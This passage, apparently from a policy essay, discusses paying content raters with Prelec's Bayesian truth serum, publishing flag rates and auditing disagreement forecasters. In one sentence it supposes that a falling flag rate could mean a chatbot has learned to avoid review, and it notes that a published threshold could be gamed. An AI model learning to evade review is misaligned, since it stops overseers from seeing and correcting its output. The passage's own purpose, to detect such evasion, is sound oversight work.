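Paying raters to match the majority would reward them for hiding the disagreement that the forecaster is supposed to learn. An alternative is to pay them using the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and scores higher if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If raters predict that 20% will call a post offensive and 30% do, those who said "offensive" score log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and the others score log(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. Raters also score higher for accurate predictions. Under Prelec's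 assumptions, a rater maximizes their expected score by being honest if everyone else is honest.

The extra question takes time, and the payments don't stop a group that coordinates its answers. Removing such groups is risky, because raters who always object to the same posts look the same in the data whether they coordinated or share an experience that other raters lack. A developer would need other evidence of coordination, such as accounts created on the same day.

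To keep operators honest, regulators or customers could ask them to publish their flag rates, but a flag rate is hard to interpret alone. A fall from 5% to 2% could mean less contentious content, a higher threshold or a chatbot that has learned to avoid review. If the company always reviews the same share of items, the rate won't change. The rate is more informative when published with the threshold and the share of contested cases among randomly reviewed unflagged items. If flags fall while that share rises from 1% to 3%, the router is missing more contested cases. However, publishing the exact threshold would help anyone trying to stay below it.

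An outside auditor could test the forecaster directly. In Rabanser and colleagues' method, the auditor runs the operator's model on a reference set and checks whether its confidence matches its accuracy. A cryptographic proof shows that the results come from the model the operator says it is using, without revealing how that model works. For disagreement forecasts, the auditor would have to compare predicted splits among raters with real ones, so every reference item would need many human ratings. The set would also have to include the kinds of cases the operator wants to hide, and the auditor may not know which those are.
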